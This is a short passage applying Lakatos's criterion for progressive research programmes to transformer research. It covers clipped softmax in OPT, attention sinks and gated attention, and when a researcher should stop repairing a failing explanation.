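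Clipped softmax, which failed in OPT, shows how the criterion applies to a transfer. One explanation is that early positions have too few tokens to attend to. If so, the outliers should shrink once the clipping accounts for the number of available tokens, and a modified version did later work. Saying that large models are more complicated would explain the failure just as well, but it doesn't lead to any prediction.

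Ran-Milo and colleagues suggest that sinks meet a computational need, and that training will meet it with whatever components an architecture offers. If every newly discovered circuit counts as support for this claim, no circuit could count against it. The claim is still testable, because it implies that a model with another way to meet the need should not form sinks. When researchers tested this with gated attention, the sinks mostly disappeared.

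Lakatos set no limit on how long a series of repairs may go without success, and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that Lakatos's criterion therefore never requires anyone to give up. Here, each repair needs a large training run, which limits how many a researcher can try. The bracket researcher could write in her plan that she will pay for two repairs, each with a new prediction, and will stop claiming that dilution explains the large model's open brackets if both predictions fail.
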